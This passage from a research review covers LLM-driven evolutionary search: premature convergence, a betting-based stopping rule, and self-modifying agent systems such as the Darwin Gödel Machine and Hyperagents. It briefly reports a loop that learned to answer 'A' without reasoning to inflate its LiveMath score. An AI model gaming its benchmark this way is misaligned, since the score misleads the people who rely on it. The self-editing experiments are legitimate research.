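Across the 65 runs with added variety, 73.8% still showed support for collapse and 53.8% showed strong support, compared with 80% strong support in the standard runs. With web search, strong support fell to 45%. The researchers call the benefits limited and inconsistent. This is fair for the scores, since only four of the 65 runs exceeded 4.6, but it understates the drop in collapse diagnoses. Some of the 65 runs avoided the diagnosis without finding good molecules, because they stayed broad or kept making small gains at a low level.

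The result for the two models together is weak evidence on whether combining them helps. GPT-4o alone averaged 4.19, slightly more than the pair. MCCE had the highest average, but it also differs from ExLLM in other ways, including the training.

Variety among the proposals also did not survive selection. With GPT-4o alone, 83% of the proposed molecules were new, compared with 12% to 34% for the four newer models. Yet the ten best molecules in every GPT-4o run shared a single scaffold. If selection keeps only the highest scorers, it soon reduces a wider range of proposals to the highest-scoring family.

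EvoDiverse changes the selection as well. In Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, this system runs a "cold" population with strict selection and a "hot" one with lenient selection. From time to time it proposes to swap a candidate $x_1$ from the cold population with a candidate $x_2$ from the hot one. If $h$ is the error to be minimised, the swap goes through with probability

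$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{-c\,(h(x_2) - h(x_1))}\right\},$$

where $c$ is positive and the system adjusts it to keep the rate of swaps roughly constant. A better candidate from the hot population always moves to the cold one. A much worse one usually stays where it is, and the loop can continue to develop it there.

On one of two molecule tasks, EvoDiverse's ten best molecules averaged 0.74, compared with 0.66 for a single population and 0.71 for two populations without swaps. A single population at a higher temperature averaged 0.59, so random variety alone made the search worse. On the other task, EvoDiverse equalled the single population, and two populations without swaps did slightly better than both. In equation discovery, EvoDiverse's best accuracy was the highest of any method in all four scientific fields.

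EvoDiverse's result on circle packing is less impressive. It scored 2.546, compared with 2.499 for a single population, but independent sampling reached 2.632 in tests by Gideoni and colleagues, which used a different model and budget. EvoDiverse's diversity measures also compare molecular structures or program text, so they do not show whether it retained more principles. Still, its better results fit the idea that promising candidates need a place where they can survive while they score poorly.

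*KernelFoundry* (2026) protects alternatives more directly. Like OpenEvolve, it divides its archive by type, but its types reflect how kernels use memory and parallel processing rather than the length and wording of the code. Ran and colleagues point out that such an archive protects only the types that its designers defined and that the search has already reached.

### Naming a better principle

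If a model never proposes the right principle, a person could name it in the prompt. Ran and colleagues did this with a principle taken from the best molecules known. They recommended a chemical family, compact heteroaryl amides, but did not give a molecule or a scaffold.

| Average best score | No hint | Hint after 40% of the budget | Hint from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.998 | 4.699 | 4.699 |
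| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.975 | 4.485 | 4.617 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.047 | 4.021 | 4.264 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.091 | 3.994 | 4.020 |

Every DeepSeek run with the hint equalled the best known score. These runs had looked stuck before the hint arrived, but the model was able to produce much better molecules, so the earlier narrowing was premature. Qwen gained nothing from the hint, whether it came at the start or later, and GPT-5.4 gained only when it had the hint from the start.

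The successful runs stayed narrow. Even with the late hint, DeepSeek's final top 50 contained only about 2.4 effective scaffolds, compared with 1.2 without it. The hint worked by moving the search to a better family, and the loop then concentrated on that family.

On kernels, naming the expert's route from the start improved 14 of 46 runs and worsened 21, and the final code took about 20% longer to run on average. Adding an outline of the implementation turned the average slowdown into a small speedup. A general warning that searches tend to settle too early, with no route named, did best. It improved 28 of 48 runs, worsened 12 and made the code about 17% faster on average. Naming the route may have committed some models to a design they could not implement well, while the warning let them choose another.

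The specific hints are more a diagnostic tool than a remedy, because the researchers wrote them knowing the reference solution. An open problem has no known solution to base such hints on, but anyone can still give the general warning.

### Two levels of narrowing

The 15-model study mostly measures how well a model improves candidates within a region, which is the $q(x \mid p, H_t)$ term in the mixture formula. The study of collapse measures which principles the search continues to use, which is the $P(p \mid H_t)$ term. A model can be good at improving candidates but poor at keeping a range of principles in use.

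Suppose principle A allows scores of up to 10 and principle B allows up to 20. Two models start at 5 and work only on A. One sets a new record in every generation and finishes at 9.8, while the other improves just five times and finishes at 7. In a comparison of the two, steady refinement would predict success. Yet the better run would also be strong evidence of collapse if it had levelled off early and someone else had already reached 20 with B. The comparison across 15 models would not reveal this because it ranks models against one another, not against a known solution.

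In both studies, more varied candidates did little to improve the final score, and successful runs often searched narrowly. Once the hinted DeepSeek runs had a good principle to refine, they behaved much like the strong optimisers in the 15-model study.

Zhang and colleagues found slightly fewer breakthroughs when a generation's good candidates were spread over several regions. This seems to count against keeping alternatives alive, but their analysis covers only the current generation and the next one. Developing a second principle uses attempts now and may help much later. In Derex and Boyd's remedy experiment, the partly separated groups scored lower at first and then progressed further. The 15-model study could not have detected such a delayed benefit, because it had at most 300 candidates per run and drew parents only from the leaders.

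Model generation might also matter. Older models that already produce varied candidates may gain little from more variety. Sonnet 5 repeated earlier molecules in 88% of its proposals, but repetition was probably not its main problem, because turning on its reasoning raised the share of new molecules from 12% to 20% without improving the best score.

No one has tested this explanation directly, which would require both kinds of measurement on the same runs. The 15-model study would be a good place to start, because its trajectories are public and an exact solver could find the best tours for 30 and 60 cities.

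### When to stop a loop that has ceased to gain

Most loops run until they use up a fixed budget, whether or not they are still improving. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) proposes a rule for stopping earlier and choosing which version to keep. The rule applies to loops that edit a prompt or a document of instructions and test each version on the same set of $n$ tasks.

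For each task, let $X$ be 1 if the new version succeeds where the current one fails, −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 if there is no difference. The average of $X$ is the gain in accuracy. The rule asks whether the expected gain per round is still at least $\varepsilon$, which the researchers set at one percentage point. It works like a bet that useful progress has ended. The bet starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it, for every task, by

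$$1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X),$$

where $\lambda$, the size of the bet, is at most 0.5. At the largest bet, an unchanged result multiplies the stake by 1.005, a newly failed task by 1.505 and a newly solved one by 0.505. The loop stops when the stake reaches 20.

With 200 tasks and no change on any of them, the stake grows by a factor of 2.7 per round and passes 20 in the fourth round. With 24 tasks it would take 26 rounds, so detecting a stall takes much longer with a small test set. A new bet starts every round so that early progress does not delay detecting a later stall. When the loop stops, the bet with the largest stake indicates when useful progress ended, and the rule returns the version from just before that point.

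With DeepSeek V4 Flash and SkillOpt, a system that edits an agent's instructions, the rule saved between 48% and 92% of the tokens on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Stopped after | Tokens saved | Accuracy of the returned version | Accuracy after the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 4 of 40 rounds | 92% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 4 of 40 rounds | 90% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | 8 of 16 rounds | 48% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

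These accuracies come from questions not used in the loop. None of the differences is statistically significant, although on OfficeQA the data are compatible with a loss of almost nine percentage points. On a fourth benchmark, SpreadsheetBench, accuracy on the loop's own test set rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, and the rule correctly let the loop continue.

Stopping early can also prevent damage. On LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the full run eventually adopted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, which raised the score because "A" was correct unusually often. The rule would have stopped this run at round 8 and returned the version from round 1. It would have done so because the loop had made no worthwhile progress for several rounds, not because it detected the cheating.

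For the same reason, the rule does not distinguish benign from premature convergence. It detects a plateau but does not measure whether better solutions exist or how many principles are in play. It also treats a stall as permanent, although the hinted DeepSeek runs on molecules show that a stalled loop can still improve a great deal when something changes.

The rule may discourage the loop from trying new principles. Suppose a new approach solves nothing new at first and fails on 10 of 200 tasks that the current version solves. At the largest bet, this one candidate multiplies the stake by about 150, enough to stop the loop at once. The rule would therefore treat a slow start on a better approach as evidence that progress has ended. The protection against false alarms is also modest. With these settings, Yin and colleagues guarantee only that a loop that is still improving will run for at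 least 20 rounds on average before a false alarm, half of a 40-round budget.

An alarm could instead prompt the loop to change direction, but it needs the right trigger. PiEvo revises its principles when results differ from its predictions, so a direction that performs as badly as predicted triggers no revision. In Ran and colleagues' kernel experiments, the detector was triggered when recent proposals had stayed on one route for two consecutive windows of 20 valid kernels, which happened in 41 of 48 runs. Without intervention, 28 of those 41 runs went on to meet all three conditions for collapse, seven were narrow but still improving, and six ended near the expert's speed. Giving the general warning at that point improved 12 of the 41 runs, worsened 10 and made little difference to the other 19.

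## Agents that design agents

In most of the loops described so far, the system that proposes changes stays the same while the design improves. But the design can itself be an AI agent, meaning a program that calls a language model, often many times per task, and may give it tools such as a file editor. Such an agent can also propose changes to its own design, and a better agent may be better at writing its successor. Models of cultural evolution usually take the innovation rate as given, but in this kind of loop it could rise as the design improves.

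### Designing from an archive of earlier agents

An early loop of this kind is Meta Agent Search, which Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, built around a "meta agent" that writes other agents. GPT-4 served as the meta agent, and the agents it wrote ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. One round works as follows:

1. The meta agent reads an archive of agents and their scores. At the start, the archive holds known designs, such as having several copies of a model debate an answer.
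2. It describes a new idea, writes it as code and checks twice that the design is novel.
3. The new agent answers a set of questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent has up to five attempts to repair it.
4. The agent joins the archive with its score, however low.

After 30 rounds, the best agent answered 53.4% of a set of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 39.0% for the best human-designed agent. It also scored about 14 points higher on reading comprehension. On science and general knowledge it scored only three or four points higher, which is about the margin of error.

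In one run, on visual puzzles, ideas seem to have built on each other. The best agent from that run improved its answers with an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored highly at first. But Hu and colleagues did not compare their search with one in which the meta agent ignores its earlier work.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, made that comparison. They ran the search three times on each of four sets of questions, with three rules for what the meta agent sees. The table shows averages across the four sets:

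| Designs in the prompt | Best agent's score during the search | Same agent's score on new questions | Average score of the 15 best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier designs | 55.0 | 52.2 | 44.0 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 60.0 | 55.9 | 51.2 |
| The seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 | 53.1 |

The best starting design scored 49.0 on new questions, and all three versions improved on it. The meta agent did worse when it saw all its earlier work than when it saw none. Showing it only the best seven designs raised the general quality of its agents, but the winning agent did no better on new questions. By the standard used here, 30 rounds of this search produced little or no accumulation. With three runs per version, a difference as small as 0.7 points is not meaningful.

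Seeing the full archive may have hurt because the prompt held 36 designs by the last round, most of them mediocre. The students with four paper planes may have had a similar problem. However, the meta agent ran on an older model, and newer ones may handle long prompts better. Including the full archive also makes each round cost more than the last, because the prompt keeps growing.

The agents resembled one another most when the meta agent saw only the best seven. El and colleagues measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between the sets of questions that two agents got right. This measure partly reflects accuracy. If two agents each answer a share $p$ of the questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, their similarity is about $p$, so accurate agents score as similar even when their designs differ. The researchers acknowledge this bias but found similar trends with a second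 measure.

Another of their results shows more directly how much the agents had in common. In each version, 6% to 8% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were missed by all 90 agents. If their mistakes had been unrelated, every question would almost certainly have been answered correctly by at least one agent, even if each agent was right only 20% of the time. The overlap may be due more to GPT-3.5, which all of the agents ran on, than to their designs.

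More capable agents can also settle too early. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), agents develop other agents within a time limit and decide for themselves when to test their work. The weaker runs often settled on a minimal design and stopped developing it. Successful runs tested sparingly and spent longer between tests. This correlation doesn't show that testing less helps, since stronger models may need fewer tests.

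### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent never changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the rewrite helps. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests on coding tasks. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration has five steps:

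1. Draw a parent from the archive.
2. Show one of the parent's failed tasks to a separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. The model sees the parent's log and the results of the hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
3. Have the parent make this change to its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks. If it does well enough, test it on 50 more, and test the very best agents on 200.
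5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}.$$

ShinkaEvolve's main rule has the same form but compares scores with the median instead of a fixed 0.5. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.050. A childless agent that solves 20% has almost the same weight, 0.047, so the search keeps selecting weak agents that it has not yet explored.

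The DGM cannot change its language models, its archive or the rule for choosing parents. Each child also has only one parent, so it cannot combine discoveries from two lineages. Some later systems address this limit by letting groups of agents share experience.

Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is expected because the search chose the best of many agents using only those 50 tasks.

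Many of the improvements were practical, such as learning to view selected lines of a file, to replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose among them. Some of these changes helped other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It had used o3-mini during its tests, and with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet instead, it beat the starting agent by little more than one point.

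### What the archive and self-editing contribute

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lack one part:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor: the starting agent edits every descendant | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

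The version without an archive hardly improved on its starting agent. But it also lacks selection, because every working child replaces its parent, even if the child is much worse. The greedy version, which selects strictly, reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. These results suggest that about 17 of the 27 points lost without an archive come from the lack of selection, and about 10 from neglecting agents other than the leader.

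These differences are uncertain because most versions had a single run. The full DGM had three runs on Polyglot, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps there are probably larger than luck alone would produce. No version was repeated on SWE-bench. The versions also had equal numbers of iterations but unequal budgets. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the fixed-editor and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each.

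### Do failures direct the edits?

Two processes could explain the best score's rise to 50%. The system may have identified the causes of its failures and fixed them. Or its edits may have helped about as often as they harmed, regardless of which failure prompted them, and selection kept the ones that happened to help.

The DGM's logs can be used to tell these apart because the system usually picks which failure to show at random. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used this in a test modelled on an experiment by Luria and Delbrück, who asked whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus. Suppose a parent fails 40 tasks and its child solves four of them. The failure shown has a 10% chance of being among those four if it has no influence on the edit, and should be among them more often if failures direct the edits.

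For each edit, the measure of directedness is

$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(F \setminus \{e\}),$$

where $Y(e)$ is 1 if the child solves the task $e$ that prompted the edit and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{Y}(F \setminus \{e\})$ is the share of the parent's other failures that it solves. The logs cover six runs: the full DGM, the fixed editor and the version without an archive, each on both benchmarks. They contain 145 edits for which the comparison is possible.

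Only 12 of the 145 edits repaired the failure that prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the failure that prompted the edit and 11.6% for the parent's other failures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. In the full DGM's run on SWE-bench, none of the 23 edits repaired the failure that prompted it.

The main test works like the betting rule for stopping a loop. For each edit, it multiplies a stake by

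$$1 + \lambda(y - q),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the edit repaired its target, $q$ is the share of all the parent's failures that it repaired, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The bet pays off if edits favour their targets. Averaged over 20 bet sizes, a stake of 1 ended at 0.15, far below the 20 needed for evidence of directed repair. The data would probably have revealed a large effect. If the failure shown had raised its own repair rate by 10 points, roughly doubling it, a related test would have detected this 96% of the time. For an effect of 6 points, the figure is 72%.

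The way the DGM passes on feedback may explain the result. The reasoning model must propose a general improvement, and the agent that implements it never sees the failure that prompted it. Early in one run, three failures in two software projects led to the same proposal: let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The proposals seem to depend more on the model's general assumptions about what a coding agent needs than on what went wrong.

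### How undirected edits can still accumulate

Rong He also measured how each edit changed the agent's overall SWE-bench score. A typical edit in the full DGM fixed about 7 and broke about 6 of the 58 tasks shared by parent and child. The average gain was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Some of this variation is noise, because each agent was tested only once. Without that noise, the standard deviation would be about 6.4 points.

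Children also kept much of their parents' advantage. The slope of the line relating a child's score to its parent's was 0.65, so a parent that scored 10 points higher than another had children that scored 6.5 points higher on average. This shows that differences between agents were largely heritable, though it is not quite a measure of copying fidelity, which concerns features rather than scores.

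Heritable variation and selection are enough to produce large gains. Suppose the effects of edits are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and children inherit everything from their parents. The best of five children would then score about 7.4 points higher than its parent on average. Four rounds of choosing the best of five would add about 30 points, the whole gain from 20% to 50%. That would take 20 working children, and the full DGM had about 39. Real progress is harder because noisy scores sometimes rank the wrong child first and better agents have less room to improve.

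Simulations that include these difficulties gave similar results. Each of the 2,000 simulated runs per version used the DGM's own rules for parents and the archive, and edits whose average effect was zero:

| SWE-bench run | Average effect of a real edit | Highest score observed | Median simulated highest score | Range of 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | +1.1 points | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
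| Fixed editor | −0.7 points | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | +0.1 points | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The version without an archive shows what edits achieve without selection. It produced about 26 working agents in a row. If each edit had added half a point on average, the agent would have gained about 13 points, but its highest score was only 3 points above its starting score.

Improvements accumulated here through inheritance and selection, not through innovations aimed at the failures the LLM was shown. This also suggests why the archive mattered so much, since a loop whose edits are as likely to harm as to help can't keep its gains unless it can return to an earlier version.

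The match shows only that such a process would be sufficient, not that the DGM worked this way, because the simulations took the spread of effects, the noise and the share of working children from the same runs they were meant to reproduce. The simulated results also range so widely that the fixed editor's 39% would not have been surprising for the full DGM, which is another reason to be cautious about comparing single runs.

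Edits could also be useful without being directed in the sense of this test. A change that removes a cause common to all failures is no more likely to repair the failure that was shown than any other. Edits whose average effect is zero are also still far better than random changes to the code would be, probably because the model has general knowledge of programming.

### Why self-editing helped

The average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. The gain per edit did not rise with the parent's score, as it should have if better agents also made better edits.

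Self-editing seems to have helped by producing more working agents. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when each agent edited itself, compared with 33% when the starting agent edited all its descendants. Between the first and second halves of the runs, the success rate rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the starting agent as editor. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% with self-editing and 23% without it.

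One possible reason is that the starting agent's file tool had to overwrite a whole file to change one line. If agents with a more precise tool did less damage to the rest of the file, the loop improved its own copying fidelity.

More working children mean more candidates for selection. In the simulations, the full DGM ended 7 points ahead of the fixed editor, even though edits had an average effect of zero in both. Much of that lead probably comes from the full DGM's larger share of working children. This kind of self-improvement is limited, because a share that starts at 43% can rise by a factor of at most 2.3.

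An edit can also look better than it is if only the surviving agents are counted. The DGM sometimes replaces the failed task with a goal its designers wrote, such as avoiding conversations too long for the model. All the well-tested children with this goal reduced the problem. However, only 18% of attempts with the goal produced a well-tested child, compared with 40% of other attempts. Across all attempts, there was no clear evidence that naming the goal helped.

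### When feedback does direct repair

Language models can use a failure to guide an edit if they see the failure. In a controlled experiment by He, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions while following short written instructions. The same model then saw one wrong answer, together with the correct one, and rewrote the instructions. The new instructions corrected the answer to that question 51.9% of the time, compared with 27.4% for other questions the model had answered wrongly.

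Yet the score fell by 19 points on average. If an edit repairs a share $r$ of the $F$ failures among $N$ questions and breaks a share $b$ of the correct answers, the score changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{rF - b(N - F)}{N}.$$

The original instructions led to 143 correct answers and 37 failures. A typical edit fixed about 10 of the failures but turned 44 correct answers into failures, often because it changed a line about the length and format of answers.

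In another version of the experiment, the instructions contained deliberate errors, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Edits again favoured the failure shown, by 60.7% to 24.4%, and this time the score rose by 5.4 points. A single bad rule caused many failures, so removing it corrected many answers.

The formula also explains why edits tend to become less useful as a design improves. As accuracy rises, an edit has fewer failures to repair and more correct answers to break. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the accuracy at which these effects cancel, $r/(r+b)$. For the original instructions, with $r = 0.28$ and $b = 0.31$, that is 47%, far below their initial 79%. For the flawed ones, with $r = 0.25$ and $b = 0.11$, it is 69%, above their initial 53%.

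The model could also misread its feedback. One of the planted rules required counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In six of 12 such cases, it diagnosed the error as a failure to follow the rule, when following the rule had caused the error. None of the 12 edits fixed the problem.

A second experiment, with an analysis plan written in advance, compared different feedback for the same failure. Qwen3-4B repaired a question 20 percentage points more often after seeing the failure on that question than after seeing a similar failure. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. For an agent that wrote programs to query a shop database, seeing a similar failure helped just as much as seeing the one to be repaired, because the two usually had the same cause.

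Directed repair did not lead to long-run accumulation in loops of eight edits that kept a new version only if its score did not drop. When Qwen3-4B started from instructions with a planted error, it gained 13 to 15 points on unseen questions by removing that error. When it started from sound instructions, it gained almost nothing. This could be benign convergence, but the experiment does not rule out that better instructions existed and the model failed to find them.

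These results come from small models, while the DGM used larger ones and passed its feedback through an intermediary. The results still show that the lack of direction in the DGM's logs is not a general property of language models. Researchers can measure direction in other systems by randomly choosing which failures the loop shows the model and recording which ones each edit repairs.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

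The DGM can change its own coding tools but not the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed change. Its design also assumes that an agent that solves its tasks better will edit itself better. That is plausible when the tasks involve coding, but there is no reason to expect an agent that becomes better at judging research papers to become better at rewriting its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed both limits by putting two agents into one editable program. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including itself. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can read the whole archive and all earlier results, so it can combine ideas from several lineages. It cannot change the evaluator, the language model, the budget or, in the main experiments, how parents are chosen.

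The rule for choosing parents also adapts to progress, because it compares each agent's score with the average score of the three best agents instead of a fixed 0.5. When that average is 0.7, an agent scoring 0.7 has about four times the weight of an equally explored agent scoring 0.5. Under the DGM's rule, the ratio would be less than two.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the original DGM. The researchers then had them predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and design reward functions, the scores used to train a simulated robot. Each version had five runs of 100 iterations, and the table shows median scores on test tasks:

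| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| DGM that people adapted to each task | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The zero scores exaggerate the gains in paper review. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5, and the initial agent scored zero only because its output was in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.71 came from learning to give a valid answer. An existing human-designed AI reviewer scored 0.63, within the confidence interval for hyperagents of 0.59 to 0.75. Hyperagents clearly beat the versions without an archive or an editable meta agent, but their lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task.

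In the robot task, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, then were tested on writing a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The adapted DGM's agents often got stuck at a local optimum, writing rewards that made the robot stand tall, while Hyperagents almost always found rewards that made it jump.

### Does the ability to improve carry over?

To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, let it write up to 50 new task agents, and measured the gain in the test score:

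| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the adapted DGM gained nothing on the same test. The starting score was again zero because the output was invalid, so part of what carried over may be the ability to make a program return valid answers. But a score of 0.63 also requires good grading, and a human-designed grader for this benchmark scored 0.67.

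The meta agents had added tools to track their own search. One tool recorded the scores of all versions and calculated whether they were still improving. Another stored notes on why changes had worked or failed. In one run, a note recorded that version 65 had over-corrected and that version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and the next entry contained a plan for stricter grounds for rejection. Many program searches lack this kind of record of failed attempts, but the meta agents created one without being told to.

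This head start did not clearly raise the final result. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations on the grading task, those from earlier runs reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the loop had learned to improve faster and faster, the gap should have grown. However, scores were already near those of the best existing grader, which may have left little room for improvement.

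Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They note that the benchmarks were finite and that the tasks, language models and evaluation stayed fixed. It is also unclear whether hyperagents use failures more effectively than the DGM did. The directedness test relied on failures being chosen at random, so it cannot be applied to the hyperagents' logs, where the meta agents choose which results to read.

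## Several agents and several models searching together

An agent that improves its own tools still searches alone, but many newer systems run several agents at once and let them exchange results. In Henrich's model, a larger group progresses faster only if its members make independent attempts. To test this in design loops, researchers have to hold total compute constant, because four agents that each get as much compute as a single agent would usually beat it even if they never communicated. They also have to check whether the added agents produce ideas that the others don't.

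### Four copies of a model or four different models

In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) compared one search with four connected searches, giving both setups the same number of language model calls. The task was Core War, a game in which small programs share a simulated memory and try to crash one another. Each search, or node, keeps its programs in a grid like OpenEvolve's. One axis is a program's length multiplied by its average survival time, and the other is the share of memory the program touches.

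Nine in ten calls mutate a stored program, and the rest write a new one. At the end of each round, every node sends its best program, the champion, to the other nodes, where it serves as an opponent and enters the grid if its cell is empty.

A single node had 250 calls per round, while each of four connected nodes had 62. The four nodes ran either copies of one model or a mixture of GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Donaghy and Rastogi then merged the four grids:

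| Set-up | Cells filled | Total fitness of the stored programs |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four copies of a model covered slightly less of the grid than one node did, although the average program they stored was about 56% fitter. Only the mixture covered more of the grid than one node. The fitness figures are less certain than the coverage figures, because a program's fitness depends on its opponents. The paper also reports fitness inconsistently, since one graph's caption gives the four copies the highest total.

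Copies of the same model duplicated one another's champions more than different models did. On nodes running GPT-5.2, only 9% of champions from other copies of GPT-5.2 fell into an empty cell, compared with 45% of those from different models. The gap was smaller on nodes running Sonnet, where the figures were 35% and 48%.

Mixing models did less for the best single program. Donaghy and Rastogi tested champions against a fixed set of human-written programs. A Haiku node's champion beat or tied 54% of them when it evolved among copies of the same model and 70% in the mixture. Sonnet's share rose only from 82.5% to 85%, well within the variation between runs. Haiku may have gained mainly by receiving programs from stronger models.

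This may explain why mixing two models did not help in Ran and colleagues' molecule search. That search kept only high scorers, whereas the Core War grid keeps an unusual program even if it is weak, and coverage directly rewards variety. The Core War result also comes from a single game, and the models differ in price, so equal numbers of calls do not mean equal cost.

### What agents gain from one another's experience

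Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, allowed self-editing agents to combine discoveries from separate lineages, which the DGM cannot do. Their system, GEA, selects two parents at a time, ranking agents by

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha_i \sqrt{\nu_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves. Its novelty, $\nu_i$, is its average distance from the four agents whose sets of solved tasks are most like its own. An agent that solves 40% of tasks with a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.12, ahead of one that solves 50% with a novelty of 0.04, which scores 0.10.

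Both parents then receive a pooled record that contains, for each parent, all past changes to its code, a failed attempt at a task, the log of that attempt and the result. Each parent uses the record to rewrite its own code, which gives two children.

Weng and colleagues ran GEA for 30 iterations and their version of the DGM for 60, so that both produced the same number of agents. Each run on SWE-bench Verified cost about $13,000. GEA's best agent solved 71.0% of the tasks in that benchmark, and the DGM's best solved 56.7%. On Polyglot, GEA's best agent scored 88.3% and the DGM's best scored 68.3%.

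The agents' tools suggest why. Of nine tools that drove the improvements, GEA's best agent had eight and the DGM's best agent had five. The DGM run also discovered the other four, but on branches that did not lead to its best agent.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing, because GEA also selects parents differently. A cleaner test would keep the pairs but hide each parent's record from the other. Weng and colleagues also report only one result per method, and He's simulations of the DGM suggest that a 14-point gap could be partly luck. The tool counts are more direct evidence that sharing brought separate discoveries together.

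*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents decide what to share. Each agent works on its own copy of the code but can read a shared folder of scored attempts, notes and reusable scripts. The system prompts each agent to write a note after every evaluation and to change direction after five evaluations without improvement.

The hardest test was a job-application exercise from Anthropic, where the goal is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The previous record was 1,363 cycles. One agent reached 1,350 and four agents reached 1,103. One agent wrote in a note that moving an operation to a less busy part of the processor had saved six cycles. It added that the same move elsewhere had slowed the program, and explained why.

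The four agents used more compute than the single agent, with 596 evaluations against 56. *Evolve Like Coral* (Qu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that both runs took about four and a half hours, so the group used roughly four times as much agent time. With a weaker model, MiniMax M2.5, four agents beat one on all 11 other tasks, but again with more evaluations. On circle packing they reached only 2.539, less than independent sampling achieved with another model in Gideoni and colleagues' tests.

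A better control is the best of four agents working separately. The connected agents beat it on all three tasks where Qu and colleagues compared them. This comparison may still not equalise compute, because the agents on the hardest tasks ran until they stopped improving. If each separate agent had stopped after 56 evaluations, the four would have used 224, less than half of 596.

Qu and colleagues also tested a single agent without notes and scripts. Its result on the processor task worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles, and it did slightly worse on two other tasks. So notes and scripts help an agent working alone, but this experiment does not measure how much agents gain from reading one another's notes.

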